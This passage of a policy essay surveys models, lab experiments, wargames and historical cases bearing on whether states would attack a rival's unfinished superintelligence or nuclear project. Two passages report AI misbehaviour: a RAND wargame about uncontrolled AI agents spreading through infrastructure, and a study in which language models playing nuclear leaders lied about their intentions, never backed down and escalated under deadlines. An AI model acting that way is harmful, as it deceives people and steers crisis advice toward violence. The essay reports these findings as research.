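- Above 8.9, both pause.

Letting the loser keep 30 per cent of the prize lowers the first threshold to 0.8. Doubling the role of luck has almost the same effect, because racing then gives a smaller advantage.

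In another case, the frontrunner has a lead that gives it an 88 per cent chance of winning if both sides make the same choice. Both still race when the cost is below about 1.4, and both pause when it is above 3.6. Between those values, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion".

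A frontrunner that pauses while the laggard races would have a strong motive to attack, but the model does not include that option. If losing control is three times as bad as winning is good, the frontrunner's expected payoff from pausing is 0.45. If it stopped the laggard, it could develop safely and get 1. An attack with an even chance of success would then be worthwhile if the losses from attacking were below about 0.27, roughly a quarter of the value of winning. If states can use force, war may be likely in situations where the model predicts a one-sided pause.

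The size of the coalition's lead in AI also matters in the worked example. If it would win the race nine times out of ten, an attack saves only 9, less than the 20 it would lose by attacking. If it would win half the time, an attack saves 45, and if it would win only one time in five, 72. This is consistent with the bargaining model, in which a stronger coalition needed less provocation, because strength in that model meant the chance of winning a war, not of finishing the race first. The coalition most likely to attack is strong enough to fight with acceptable losses but behind in the race, a combination that models with equal sides leave out.

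Katzke and Futerman worry about an attack in the other direction, by China or Russia on an American project. Their game lets states only cooperate or race, so they make this argument in prose. If spies can steal the leader's work, other states will keep up and the leader will gain little. If spies can't steal it, those states may attack instead. A state that thinks it could still win the race has less reason to attack, but a race that close leaves the leader no time for safety.

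### Repetition and information

Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can often cooperate, because each can punish the other in later rounds for cheating. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI may end the game, leaving no later round for punishment. In their repeated version, AGI has some chance of arriving in each round. Until it does, countries earn ordinary returns from AI, which may be higher under a cautious programme than an accelerated one.

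With the earlier numbers and a shared loss of 10, accelerating alone is worth 6 more than restraint if AGI arrives in that round. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent per round, and each country sticks to its choice, restraint can last if a cautious programme earns 0.67 more per round. If the chance is 50 per cent, the programme must earn 6 more. An agreement that works while AGI is distant may therefore fail as it gets close. A country can help sustain restraint by threatening to accelerate if the other cheats, but only if it can detect the cheating. In Root's model, repeating the game makes the rivalry worse.

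Knowing more about the other side can also make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that divide their effort between safety and speed. Each state may know neither side's capability, only its own, or both. A state that learns it is far behind may stop cutting corners on safety, but two states that learn they are nearly equal in capability may abandon safety to get ahead.

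Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that states that know neither side's capability take no more risk than states that know only their own. Revealing both capabilities is safer when luck plays a large part in who wins, but it can be more dangerous when the better performer almost always wins and the two states are very hostile.

In the extreme case where the better performer always wins and everyone knows both capabilities, the chance of disaster depends on the size of the gap between them. With hostility at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, shrinking the leader's advantage from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the chance of disaster from one third to two thirds. Emery-Xu et al. leave out preventive attack, but their formula implies that sabotage would make the rest of the race safer if it widened the lead and more dangerous if it brought the laggard nearly level.

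The missile race of the 1950s is an example of what states may do when they know only their own capability. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Governments may find AI even harder to assess. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side might think it was winning.

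### Proofs and assumptions

A model that uses the word "preemption" does not necessarily include force. Root uses the word to mean a strike, Tan to mean deploying first, and Roussel and colleagues to mean a situation in which both sides race. The table lists the players in each game and shows whether any of them can attack.

| Model | Players | Can anyone attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Root | United States and China | Yes, by sabotage and, in one version, a strike |
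| Patell and Guest | A builder and a state that fears it | Yes, the fearful state |
| Abraham and colleagues | Two identical countries | No |
| *The Manhattan Trap* | Two identical states | No |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Two sides, equal in the main version | No |
| Tan | Two identical states, except in their beliefs about safety | No |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* | A frontrunner and a laggard | No |
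| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Two states that may differ in capability | No |

All of these models have two players, so they leave out free riding and disagreement within a coalition. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding competitors would leave less room for a pause.

The formulas follow from the assumptions by algebra, but no experiment has measured the payoffs, such as the value of winning or the harm from losing control. The 15 per cent risk in Roussel and colleagues' model comes from surveys of AI researchers. Modellers also tend to assume that both sides want to win, but Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If a rival has no such aim, treating it as a competitor could start a race.

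Roussel and colleagues hope that a pause is becoming more likely because experts, governments and the public have grown more worried about losing control. But leaders may also be raising their estimates of the prize. If the value of winning and the harm from disaster both double in the worked example, restraint is no easier to sustain, because the prize still outweighs the risk by the same ratio. The attacker's losses from an attack stay the same, but the amount the attack saves rises from 27 to 54.

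## Experiments, surveys and wargames

Nobody can measure what a government would gain by finishing a superintelligence first, but an experimenter can pay people to play a game with known gains and losses and see whether they attack when attacking would earn them more.

### Bargaining while power shifts

*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) turned Fearon's model of preventive war into a game for 72 students. One player proposes how to divide a dollar, and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection starts a war that costs each player 20 cents, and the winner takes the whole dollar in that round and every later one. The player who receives the offer would win a war with probability 0.7 in the first round but only 0.3 from the second round on. After each round, a computer decides at random whether the game continues.

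The chance of another round represents δ, the weight on the future. Tingley set it at 0.7 for half the students and 0.3 for the rest. At 0.7, no first-round offer can match the value of fighting, so the declining player should always reject. At 0.3, an offer of 73 cents is enough to prevent a fight.

Once the students had some practice, declining players rejected 63 per cent of first offers when the game was likely to continue and 51 per cent when it was not. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve. The second figure is so high partly because rising players offered an average of 63 cents, less than the declining player needed. Among offers of at least 70 cents, the rejection rates were 61 and 35 per cent. This much clearer difference fits Fearon's model, which predicts that people are more inclined to fight now if they expect to live with a stronger rival for a long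 time.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, ran a larger test with 470 students in Nanjing. Their game has two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. The rising player makes an offer, and the declining player accepts it or fights. A war ends the game and costs each player 5 tokens, and the winner gets all 20. In the basic version, the declining player would win with probability 0.8 in the first stage and 0.3 in the second. Fighting in the first stage therefore earns the declining player an average of 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens. The rising player can offer at most 10 tokens in the first stage and has no reason to offer any in the second, so a rational declining player always attacks.

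Abbink and colleagues then varied the odds and the cost of war. The last column of the table covers only cases where the rising player offered all 10 tokens in the first stage.

| Chance of winning now | Cost of war | Value of attacking | Predicted attacks | Actual attacks | Attacks after a full offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 | 7 | 0% | 27% | 8% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 9 | 0% | 41% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 11 | 100% | 57% | 47% |
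| 0.8 | 1 | 15 | 100% | 72% | 65% |

People attacked less than predicted where war was the rational choice, and more than predicted where peace was. Some of this is unavoidable, because when the predicted rate is 0 or 100 per cent, any mistake or whim can only move the actual rate towards the middle. The steady rise in attacks down the table is more informative. In theory, players should switch from peace to war once the value of attacking passes 10 tokens, but there was no such jump. If governments behave similarly, a condition such as sL > K can indicate whether an attack is more or less likely, but a coalition just above the threshold may well hold back and one just below it may attack.

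The rising players acted much as Fearon and Powell would expect. In the basic version, they offered all 10 tokens in more than half of the first stages, and an average of less than half a token in the second stage. They could announce their second-stage offer in advance, but the announcements did not affect the declining players' decisions.

When the computer enforced rising players' announcements, attacks fell from 57 to 44 per cent, though theory predicts none. In 42 per cent of cases the rising player promised less than the 11 tokens that war was worth, and most of those promises led to an attack. But declining players also attacked after 32 per cent of the promises that were large enough. A coalition could therefore still attack a rival that found a credible way to restrain itself, such as the deposits and guarantees Patell and Guest discuss, either because the rival offered too little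 or even though it offered enough.

Conversation reduced attacks more than enforcement did. Allowing two minutes of free-form messages before each round cut attacks to 29 per cent, and keeping the same two players together for all 20 rounds cut them to 37 per cent, although war remained the rational choice in both versions. Players who could talk often agreed on five tokens in each stage, which left the declining player relying on the other's goodwill. Declining players rejected an offer of five tokens 66 per cent of the time without messages and 31 per cent of the time with them.

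This trust cost little. A declining player who settled for an equal split gave up one token on average, worth about three American cents, and avoided a one in five chance of losing the war. Diplomacy may achieve less when a government expects to lose its independence. Abbink and colleagues also point out that losing a few yuan is nothing like losing hundreds of millions of lives in a war between the United States and China. In the version where war cost the most, attacks almost disappeared in the later rounds, which is encouraging for rivals that both have nuclear weapons. However, the experiment increased the losses from war and kept the prize the same, whereas a superintelligence might increase both.

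### Fighting to end a rivalry

Powell's other route to war, in which a state fights to stop paying for deterrence, needs no shift in power. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested a version of it with 72 students in Los Angeles. Two equal players have 100 points to divide each round, and each must spend 30 on arms. They choose once, at the start, whether to split the points or fight. If both choose to split, each keeps 20 points a round. If either chooses to fight, a coin toss decides the winner and the fight destroys 30 points. In every later round, the winner collects 100 points without having to arm, and the loser gets nothing.

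When the game lasted only one round, fighting was worth 5 points and splitting 20, and 27 per cent of players chose to fight. With a 50 per cent chance of each further round, fighting was worth 55 and splitting 40, and 63 per cent fought. With a 75 per cent chance, fighting was worth 155 and splitting 80, and 66 per cent fought. Theory predicts that nobody would fight in the first case and everybody would in the other two. Players were clearly more willing to fight when the game might continue, but about a third refused even when fighting was worth nearly twice as much as splitting. McBride and Skaperdas suspect that some of them disliked the risk.

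Such caution did little to prevent fights, because either player could start one alone. About half of the pairs fought in the one-round game. The share rose to 87 per cent when the game had a 50 per cent chance of continuing, and to 92 per cent when the chance was 75 per cent. Similarly, if each member of a coalition can attack alone, one willing member is enough to start a fight.

A fight in this game destroys 30 points no matter how heavily the players have armed. *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on the experiment, argues that cooperation becomes more likely if the damage grows with the weapons on each side. That assumption better describes rivals with nuclear arsenals.

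### Attacking out of fear

The attackers in those games had something to gain. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) removed that motive. Two strangers each started with 1,500 yen, and for one minute either could press a button. The first to press paid 100 yen, made the other lose 1,000 and stopped the other from striking back. If neither pressed, both kept everything. Nearly half the participants pressed the button. When only one player in each pair had a button, 1 in 26 used it, so spite explains very little of the attacks.

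Fear of this kind can lead enough players to press that the fear is justified. If the two players are equally quick, pressing is the better choice for a player who thinks the chance that the other will press is above 0.18. Nearly half did press, so the frightened players were right to do so. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) repeated the game with 176 students, who started with 1,000 yen and stood to lose 500, which raises the break-even probability to one third. Only 19 per cent pressed, so on average those who did would have earned more by waiting. Men pressed far more often than women, 30 per cent against 5, which matters when applying the overall rate to a government or general staff made up mostly of men.

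These are pre-emptive attacks in the strict sense, so the results apply better to the rival than to the coalition. The rival may expect an attack on its project and be tempted to strike first with whatever it has.

*War or Peace?* recruited participants from the United States, China and Japan. Those who had chosen to attack could switch to a second button for a purely defensive strike, and more than half did so in each country, whatever the opponent's nationality. Chinese and Japanese participants were less willing to switch when they faced each other, but even in those pairings only 15 per cent of all the Chinese participants and 24 per cent of all the Japanese kept the offensive strike. If governments have similar preferences, a reliable defence against the finished project would remove much of the motive for attacking it.

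Governments also decide in groups. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (2016), Mifune, Hizen and colleagues had 399 students play the button game alone or in teams of three. Players had five minutes to decide, which teams spent discussing the choice. About 40 per cent of individuals attacked another individual, and teams attacked other teams at roughly the same rate. But teams facing a single person attacked about twice as often.

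This surprised the experimenters, who had expected people to attack groups more because groups seem more frightening. They suggest that the teams worried about having more to lose in total, or wrongly expected a lone opponent to panic. A coalition might make the same mistake about a single rival. But all members of a team had the same money at stake and paid the same for an attack, so the experiment left out the free riding and unequal risks that divide real coalitions.

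### A small lead

Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, studied the fear of attack in a game of many rounds. At any point a player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all earnings so far, earned much less afterwards and could no longer strike. The attacker gained no money. They found no pure nastiness, but players strongly feared it. In some conditions up to 80 per cent of players struck, though other pairs trusted each other and stayed at peace.

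Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added weapons to this game and ran it with 228 students in Australia. In each of 12 rounds, a player can buy one rocket for A$1. A strike costs A$1.50 and ruins the player with fewer rockets, or both players if they have the same number. Neither rockets nor strikes earn money, so players who care only about money, and expect the same of their opponents, should never buy or strike.

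| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Both start with no rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| One starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| One starts half a rocket ahead, and the two can trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |
| Both start with no rockets and cannot see the other's | 3 of 29 (10%) |

The second version comes closest to the coalition's position, because one side is stronger but the other could soon overtake it. Nine of the 30 leaders struck in the first round. Fifteen of the 21 strikes came when the players were half a rocket apart, so a single purchase could reverse the lead. Seven of the nine pairs that stayed at peace had a gap of at least one and a half rockets. Leaders had some reason to worry, because in four pairs the leader neither struck nor bought a rocket in the first round, and the other player later took the lead and struck.

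Trade made a large difference even though players gained only modestly from it. Players who split the trading money equally, as nearly all did, got A$3.50 a round instead of the A$1.70 to A$3.40 they could earn alone. A strike ended the trade. By this evidence, a coalition that cuts its economic ties with a rival to slow the project also removes one of its own reasons not to attack.

Secrecy reduced attacks even more, apparently because a player who could not see the other's rockets risked striking an equal or stronger opponent. This fits Baliga and Sjöström's argument that ambiguity can protect a weak state. But players still spent about as much on rockets as before, so the arms race continued.

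### Students and governments

Almost all of this evidence comes from students who earned roughly $10 to $30 for about an hour's play. Tingley doubts that the chance of another round would affect professionals in the opposite way. He thinks people with experience of shifting power might reach the theoretical prediction sooner. In his own students' first set of games, the chance of another round had no effect on the overall rejection rate, but they moved towards the prediction with practice. When Tingley ran the game with a game theory class, students who had already heard the lecture on repeated games rejected first offers about 9 percentage points more often than those who had not, though the sample was too small to rule out no effect.

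A harder problem is that the experimenters told the players how far power would shift, when, and with what odds. Officials would have to argue about each of these before deciding anything. The games also make war decisive, as Fearon's model does. They show only that the commitment problem is strong enough to make ordinary people fight over a few tokens, without hatred, ideology or a misunderstanding of the rules. The percentages should not be applied to governments, because small changes in the game change them a great deal.

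### Public support for a strike

Elected leaders considering an attack also have to think about voters. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks, in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), asked British and American adults about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some respondents read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not, but the descriptions otherwise matched. Support for a military strike was more than ten percentage points lower when the country was a democracy.

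Respondents found a democracy with nuclear weapons less threatening (a lower L in the simple test) and had stronger moral objections to attacking it. The regime made much less difference to the cost they expected from an attack (K) or its perceived chance of success (s). The test leaves out moral objections, though they could stop a government whose calculation favoured an attack.

Mark Bell and Kai Quek found in 2018 that the Chinese public shares this reluctance to use force against democracies. If the same attitudes applied to AI, Chinese public opinion would discourage an attack on an American project more than American opinion would discourage an attack on a Chinese one. But the Chinese government may feel less bound by public opinion.

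Tingley cites earlier research in which conservatives supported preventive action more than liberals did. Support can also be broad after a shock. Mifune and colleagues note that after the September 11 attacks, a substantial majority of Americans approved of President Bush's doctrine of striking first.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites other recent survey experiments suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when backed by automated systems, because they leave less to human control. A rival could therefore discourage an attack by automating its response, but this would increase the risk of accidental nuclear war.

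Surveys like these can isolate what makes an attack more or less popular, which is hard to do with historical wars. But respondents risk nothing by approving of a strike, and they accept the description they are given. In a real crisis they would also hear the government's case, the rival's denials and the opposition's doubts. Respondents know what a nuclear weapon does, but many might not see a data centre as a threat. And a government that chose covert sabotage would not need to persuade the public beforehand.

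### Wargames and simulated crises

A wargame can include more of what officials would face, such as incomplete reports and arguments within a team. In a RAND exercise, participants advised the American president after a cyberattack, then advised the president again about a week later in game time, after learning that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and damaging economies and armed forces, for no known reason. The participants were responding to AI that had already escaped, whereas the coalition has to decide what to do before the rival's system exists.

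RAND's Breakwater game from April 2026, which covers the rivalry between the United States and China over AI and includes preventive cyberattacks, is closer to that decision. In any such game, the design affects how often players attack. A team that is given a cyberattack as an option may choose it more readily than a government that would have to conceive it, prepare it and get it approved. If players are told that the rival is two years from superintelligence, they also don't have to decide whether to believe it. Wargames are therefore more useful for learning what players overlook, or how they justify an attack, than for estimating how likely an attack is.

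Payne, at King's College London, had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. One power had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and an inclination to take risks. The models played 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. The crises included tests of an alliance, contests over resources, fear of a first strike and threats to a regime's survival.

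On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from total surrender through diplomacy and conventional operations to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it meant to do, and could lie. Occasionally, a random accident replaced a move with a more violent one, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew. At most, the models reduced the level of violence. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. The students in Nanjing were much more willing to accept decline. In the basic version of their game, 43 per cent of declining players did not fight in the first stage, although fighting was worth more.

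Deadlines changed how well the models did. In games without a time limit, Claude won every game against the other models and GPT-5.2 won none. In games with one, Claude won only a third and GPT-5.2 won three quarters. Payne describes one model that seemed passive without a deadline but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. A coalition also faces a deadline when a rival's project nears completion, so it might abandon its earlier restraint too. The evidence is thin, though, because each win rate is based on at most eight games and the AI companies have since released stronger models that may play differently.

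It is also doubtful that the models behave as people would. Payne cites an earlier study of a crisis between the United States and China, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. He argues that simulations are useful only if researchers check them against known patterns of human reasoning. The models' tendencies could still affect a real decision, because defence ministries and intelligence agencies are exploring how AI could support their judgement in crises. Leaders who asked such a system whether to attack a rival's project might get advice that left out the option of accepting a weaker position.

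## How often strong states have attacked unfinished weapons programmes

Several governments have considered attacking an enemy that was building its first nuclear weapon, and some drew up detailed plans, but they left the programme alone and accepted a weaker position. Other governments did attack. These are the closest historical cases to the coalition's problem.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. A strike counts if a government ordered it so as to delay the other country's bomb. Serious consideration includes a leader or minister arguing privately for a strike, or one government asking another to carry one out.

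A later survey by Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, covers the period up to 2007 and finds more than a dozen attacks, all on the programmes of just four countries: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Enemies of six other countries (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, China and North Korea) seriously considered attacking before the target had a nuclear arsenal, but did not. The true number of these unexecuted plans is probably higher, because a government can keep an abandoned plan secret for decades.

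### Which programmes drew attacks

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack another state's nuclear weapons programme, or seriously consider it, when the two had a history of violent conflict, when the state building the bomb was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. All three factors affect how threatening the bomb would be, which is L in the simple test.

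Israel had fought Iraq in 1948 and 1973 before it bombed the Osiraq reactor. It did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, although Algeria may also have wanted a bomb. Fuhrmann thinks this was partly because Israel and Algeria had never fought a major war. He also notes that every country without nuclear weapons that suffered a strike was undemocratic, while Australia, Britain, France and India all considered or built nuclear weapons without being attacked for it.

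Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of earlier conflict. An effect that large would arise by chance about one time in 200. Rerunning the code checks the arithmetic but not whether the list of cases is complete.

More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of condemnation seemed to deter attackers. Leaders have often said otherwise. Indian officials who decided against bombing a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s, for example, feared that "the international community would condemn us". The finding does not establish that K is irrelevant, because there are so few attacks to study that a statistical test can easily miss a factor that decided two or three of them, and the retaliation that leaders expected is hard to measure from outside.

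Syria is a better guide to how L and K work together, because two governments considered attacking the same target in the same year. In 2007, Israel's prime minister asked President Bush to bomb a reactor at al Kibar. Bush was sure the US Air Force could destroy it but expected "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without warning, so he declined. Israel bombed it that September. Both countries had a high chance of success, but a Syrian bomb would have threatened Israel far more than the United States. The state with the most to lose acted alone, as in the coalition with one especially exposed member.

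In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) applied their findings to Iran and judged an attack less likely than press coverage implied, partly because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. Israel attacked in 2025, after it and Iran had exchanged direct strikes in 2024, so the attack is more consistent with their theory than with their forecast.

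### The attacks

The table lists the main attacks on the nuclear facilities of countries that did not yet have a bomb. Those up to 2007 come from Fuhrmann. The later ones come mainly from *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

| Date | Attacker | Target | Was a war already under way? |
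|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–1944 | Britain, its allies and saboteurs | Heavy water plant in occupied Norway, and a ferry carrying heavy water | Yes |
| September 1980 | Iran | Osiraq reactor, Iraq | Yes |
| June 1981 | Israel | Osiraq reactor, Iraq | Not between Israel and Iraq |
| From March 1984 | Iraq | Bushehr power plant, Iran | Yes |
| 1991 | United States | Many Iraqi facilities | Yes |
| January 1993 | United States | Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant, Iraq | No, but a dispute over inspections after the Gulf War |
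| December 1998 | United States and Britain | Iraqi machine tool plant | No, but a continuing conflict over Iraq's weapons |
| September 2007 | Israel | Al Kibar reactor, Syria | No |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel | Several Iranian facilities | No |
| 22 June 2025 | United States | Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, Iran | Yes, between Israel and Iran |
| From 28 February 2026 | United States and Israel | Iran, including Natanz and other nuclear sites | No, but the fighting of June 2025 had ended only eight months earlier |

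The table leaves out covert sabotage, such as the Stuxnet malware. It also leaves out the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because Iraq had no active programme to attack, and the Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, because Israel already had nuclear weapons.

Counts of such attacks differ widely because scholars disagree about whether to include wartime bombing. Iraq, for example, hit Bushehr as part of a campaign against Iran's whole economy. The Belfer Center's 2011 paper *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* excludes such raids and counts arguably only three attacks aimed specifically at a nuclear programme: those on the Norwegian plant, Osiraq and al Kibar. Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime attacks by 2012.

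The attacks of 1981, 2007 and June 2025 are the most relevant to a coalition at peace with its rival, because none came during or soon after a war between the attacker and the target. Israel began all three. The United States, whose resources most resemble the coalition's, joined only the third, nine days after it started. Three such attacks since 1945 is about one every 27 years. But the third led to another attack on Iran within nine months, so this average may be a poor guide to the present risk.

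The attack in 2026 also began a much larger war. American and Iranian negotiators had held indirect talks in Geneva two days earlier. The White House said that its aims from the first day included ensuring that Iran never got a nuclear weapon (Nuclear News, *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities*, 2026). President Trump said of possible American casualties, "that often happens in war" (Gambrell, Toropin and colleagues, *US, Israel launch 'major combat operations' in Iran*, 2026).

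Attackers have usually struck earlier than theory suggests. In the model by Bas and Coe, the coalition watches the programme and attacks when a bomb seems imminent. But the Belfer Center notes that attackers had mostly struck enemies suspected of developing a nuclear option, not those on the threshold of a weapon. The al Kibar reactor, for example, had not yet started operating when Israel bombed it. An early attack makes sense if the target will be harder to destroy later, as in the example where the rival spread its work over several sites. Israel's attack on Iran in 2025 was closer to the model. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, not far short of weapons grade, when Israel attacked.

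### Whether a large power gap makes an attack more likely

The bargaining model suggested that a dominant coalition might attack slightly more readily than an evenly matched one. In *Unfair Fights*, Schub (2017) argues that the difference is substantial and tests this on states whose rivals were pursuing nuclear weapons.

Schub adds two considerations to the standard model. A war against a weak state does less damage to the attacker than a war against a strong one, and its outcome is more certain, which matters to leaders who dislike risk. He measures the uncertainty by multiplying the chance of winning by the chance of losing, which gives 0.25 for an even contest but only 0.09 for a coalition that would win nine times in ten. An evenly matched state will therefore accept a larger loss of power than that coalition would to avoid gambling on a war.

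Schub's early poster of the results covers 113 cases of a state facing a rival with a nuclear programme, and compares the two sides' military spending. The estimated probability of preventive conflict was 16 per cent for a pair as evenly matched as Egypt and Iraq, and 37 per cent for a pair as unequal as the United States and Iraq. These figures apply to states that were already rivals, so we can infer little from them about countries on good terms.

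If Schub is right, a coalition with most of the world's resources is more dangerous to a weak rival than to a near equal. He is hopeful about the United States and China, since only a large shift in power should make war attractive to either. But an AI project might produce such a shift, and military spending is an imperfect measure of how much damage a war would do.

### When the stronger side held back

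The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and some prominent people wanted it to use that advantage. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He hoped the Soviets would give way, but he conceded in a 1959 interview that you can't make such a threat unless you are prepared to have your bluff called.

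John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who advised the American government on nuclear weapons, favoured attacking the Soviet Union. *Life* magazine's obituary quoted him as saying in 1950 that if others wanted to bomb it tomorrow, he would ask "why not today?" The American nuclear monopoly had ended by then, but he thought war was inevitable. On that assumption, L includes the damage from a later war against a better-armed enemy, so there is little reason to wait.

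American planners had good reason to think s was low. The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In May 1949, a committee of senior officers studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself force a surrender or seriously hinder a Soviet advance into Western Europe. K therefore included the possible loss of America's main allies. The danger also seemed distant, since the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Many officials also found starting a war repugnant, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly ruled out preventive war in June 1950.

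China looked like an easier target. President Kennedy put L very high because, according to Fuhrmann and Kreps, he worried that China's form of government and ideological fervour would make it more aggressive once it had a bomb. Fuhrmann writes that the options included sending saboteurs from Taiwan and using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities. In July 1963, Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator at the test ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

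A State Department study in 1964 put L much lower than Kennedy had. It concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not alter the military balance enough to justify great political damage or military risks, and that an attack would probably only buy time. That September, President Johnson and his advisers decided to accept a Chinese test rather than launch an unprovoked, unilateral attack. They left open a strike if war began for some other reason, and they approached Moscow again without success.

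China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. Destroying the suspected plutonium reactor would not have prevented the test, so a strike's chance of success, s, was lower than an observer would have estimated by counting bombers and known targets.

North Korea had far fewer resources than the United States in 1994, but it could do enormous harm to South Korea. The crisis began when inspectors found irregularities at its nuclear plants and North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Defence Secretary William Perry considered the programme so dangerous that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". The Pentagon was confident it could destroy the facilities at Yongbyon, but the CIA thought North Korea might already have separated enough plutonium for one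 or two bombs, and nobody could be sure of finding it.

In 1994, American commanders expected a war with North Korea to cause about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first three months. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and obtained an offer to freeze the North Korean nuclear programme. In the Agreed Framework that followed, the United States and its allies promised to supply new reactors, and North Korea promised to remain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. But in 1994 American leaders had an alternative that looked much better than war or doing nothing, and a coalition without such an alternative might decide differently.

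Some decisions not to attack were much closer. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant, and India called it off at the last minute. The strike could have gone ahead with similar leaders and the same balance of power, and Fuhrmann thinks war might well have followed.

### Why rare attacks do not show that the threat is weak

Lists of nuclear programmes omit states that never started one because they feared an attack. Suppose 100 states want a nuclear weapon, and each has a stronger enemy that would attack the project in 90 cases and tolerate it in the other 10. If every state judges its enemy correctly, and those that would be attacked choose not to build, only 10 build. A historian would find 10 programmes and no attacks, although the stronger state was willing to attack in 90 of the 100 cases.

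Now suppose that five of the 90 states whose enemies are willing to use force misjudge those enemies and build anyway. There are then 15 programmes, and five of them are attacked. Only a third of programmes suffer an attack, even though 90 per cent of enemies were willing to use force.

The absence of attacks does not prove that the threat of attack deterred anyone, either. If only ten states had wanted a weapon and no enemy had been willing to attack, the historian would have found the same ten programmes and no attacks. To learn whether the threat worked, a researcher has to find out why the other states did not try to build a weapon.

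According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026), Iran's leaders concluded between late 2023 and early 2025 that brandishing their nuclear programme might invite an attack. They quietly continued work on turning nuclear material into a weapon, rather than rushing to build a bomb, and tried to reduce tensions with their enemies. The threat of attack affected how fast and how openly Iran worked but did not make it give up, and its restraint did not prevent the attacks of 2025.

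The same problem affects Schub's comparison. Weak states with powerful enemies have the best reason not to start a weapons programme, so those that do are unusual. If they start because they correctly expect their enemies not to attack, his figures understate how willing strong states are to attack weak ones. If they start because they are exceptionally hostile, his figures may overstate it. Schub acknowledges this possible problem in his poster.

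A coalition that has found a project faces a rival that the threat of attack did not deter, so the relevant figure for its behaviour in the example is the one in three programmes that suffered an attack. But that figure depends on how well rivals judge their enemies. They have had eighty years to learn how governments respond to nuclear programmes, and they might misjudge much more often with a new kind of project. If half of the 90 misjudged, there would be 55 programmes and 45 attacks, so 82 per cent of programmes would suffer an attack, even though no enemy had become more willing to use force.

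### How closely nuclear programmes resemble a bid for decisive advantage

A first nuclear weapon makes a state much harder to conquer, but it does not let that state dictate terms to everyone else. *Additional Cases*, an appendix to a study of conflicts in which only one side had nuclear weapons, reports that a standard database counts sixteen such wars. The weaker side was willing to fight in all of them. Fuhrmann cites research on more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001, which found that nuclear powers were no more successful than other states at forcing concessions.

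The loss from a rival's finished nuclear programme is therefore smaller than the loss from a project that would deliver a decisive strategic advantage. With s = 0.5 and K = 20, as in the earlier examples, a government would attack a superintelligence project if it put the loss at L = 100, but would tolerate a neighbour's first bomb if it put that loss at L = 30.

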